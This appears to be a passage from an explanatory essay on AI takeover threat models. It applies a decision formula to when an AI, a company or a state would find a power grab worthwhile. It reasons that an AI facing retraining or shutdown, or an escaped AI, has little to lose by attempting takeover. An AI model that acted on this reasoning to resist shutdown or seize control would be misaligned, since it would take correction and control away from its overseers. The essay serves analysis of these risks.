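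A reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* was more pessimistic, expecting AI with goals very different from ours to see almost no value in its best peaceful option. *S* would then be close to zero, and even a poor chance of success might be worth taking. But different goals alone don't make peace worthless. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi could do a lot of calculating with computers it had earned or rented, if people let it keep them. Its best peaceful option is worthless mainly if people plan to retrain it or switch it off.

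People can therefore try to influence the choice by giving AI systems better goals, making takeover harder, or improving the peaceful option by paying the systems or promising not to delete them. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which societies do partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it unlikely to succeed. Efforts to make takeover unlikely to succeed have already failed against an AI with a DSA, so whether it tries depends on its motivations.

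### What small actors and incumbents have to lose

Under the same formula, the chance of success an actor needs for an attempt to be worthwhile depends on its starting share of the world's resources. Suppose it gets everything if it succeeds and loses everything if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, the chance it needs equals its starting share. If it has diminishing returns, such that it needs four times the resources to be twice as satisfied, the chance it needs is the square root of its starting share.

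| Starting share | Chance needed if every unit counts equally | Chance needed with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A small actor may therefore take risks that a superpower would not, even though failure would destroy it. Small actors mostly don't try, because their chances are even lower than the minimums in the table. Under the made-up rule in the discussion of majorities, a side with 1% of the world's resources wins only 0.01% of the time, so its chance would have to be 100 times higher for an attempt to make sense. Under that rule, an actor that values every unit of resources equally shouldn't attack until it has more than half of the world's total. If AI gave small actors a much better chance than this, many more of them would have a reason to try.

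An actor's share isn't always a good measure of what it has to lose. The founders of a promising AI company may own a tiny fraction of the world, but they can expect to become very rich without breaking the law, and they could spend the rest of their lives in prison if they attempt a coup. An escaped AI that expects its developer to find and delete it next week has almost nothing to lose.

A superpower is already doing well under rules it helped write, and a failed war could destroy its cities. It can instead demand better terms as its power grows, as in the bargaining model, and if others reject a demand, it still has most of what it had. A superpower with a growing lead in AI is therefore more likely to use that lead to pressure others than to conquer them, unless it expects to lose the lead soon.

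A dominant company is in a weaker position, because it depends on a government to protect its property. Christiano wrote in a comment on Grace's guide that he thought such a company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. Fear of confiscation would make most companies behave well. But if a company learned that the government would seize its AI anyway, it would have less to lose by acting first.

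These comparisons treat each state or company as one agent, which can be misleading. Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A president who is about to lose an election, and perhaps go to prison, may be willing to gamble even when the country would be better off leaving things as they are.
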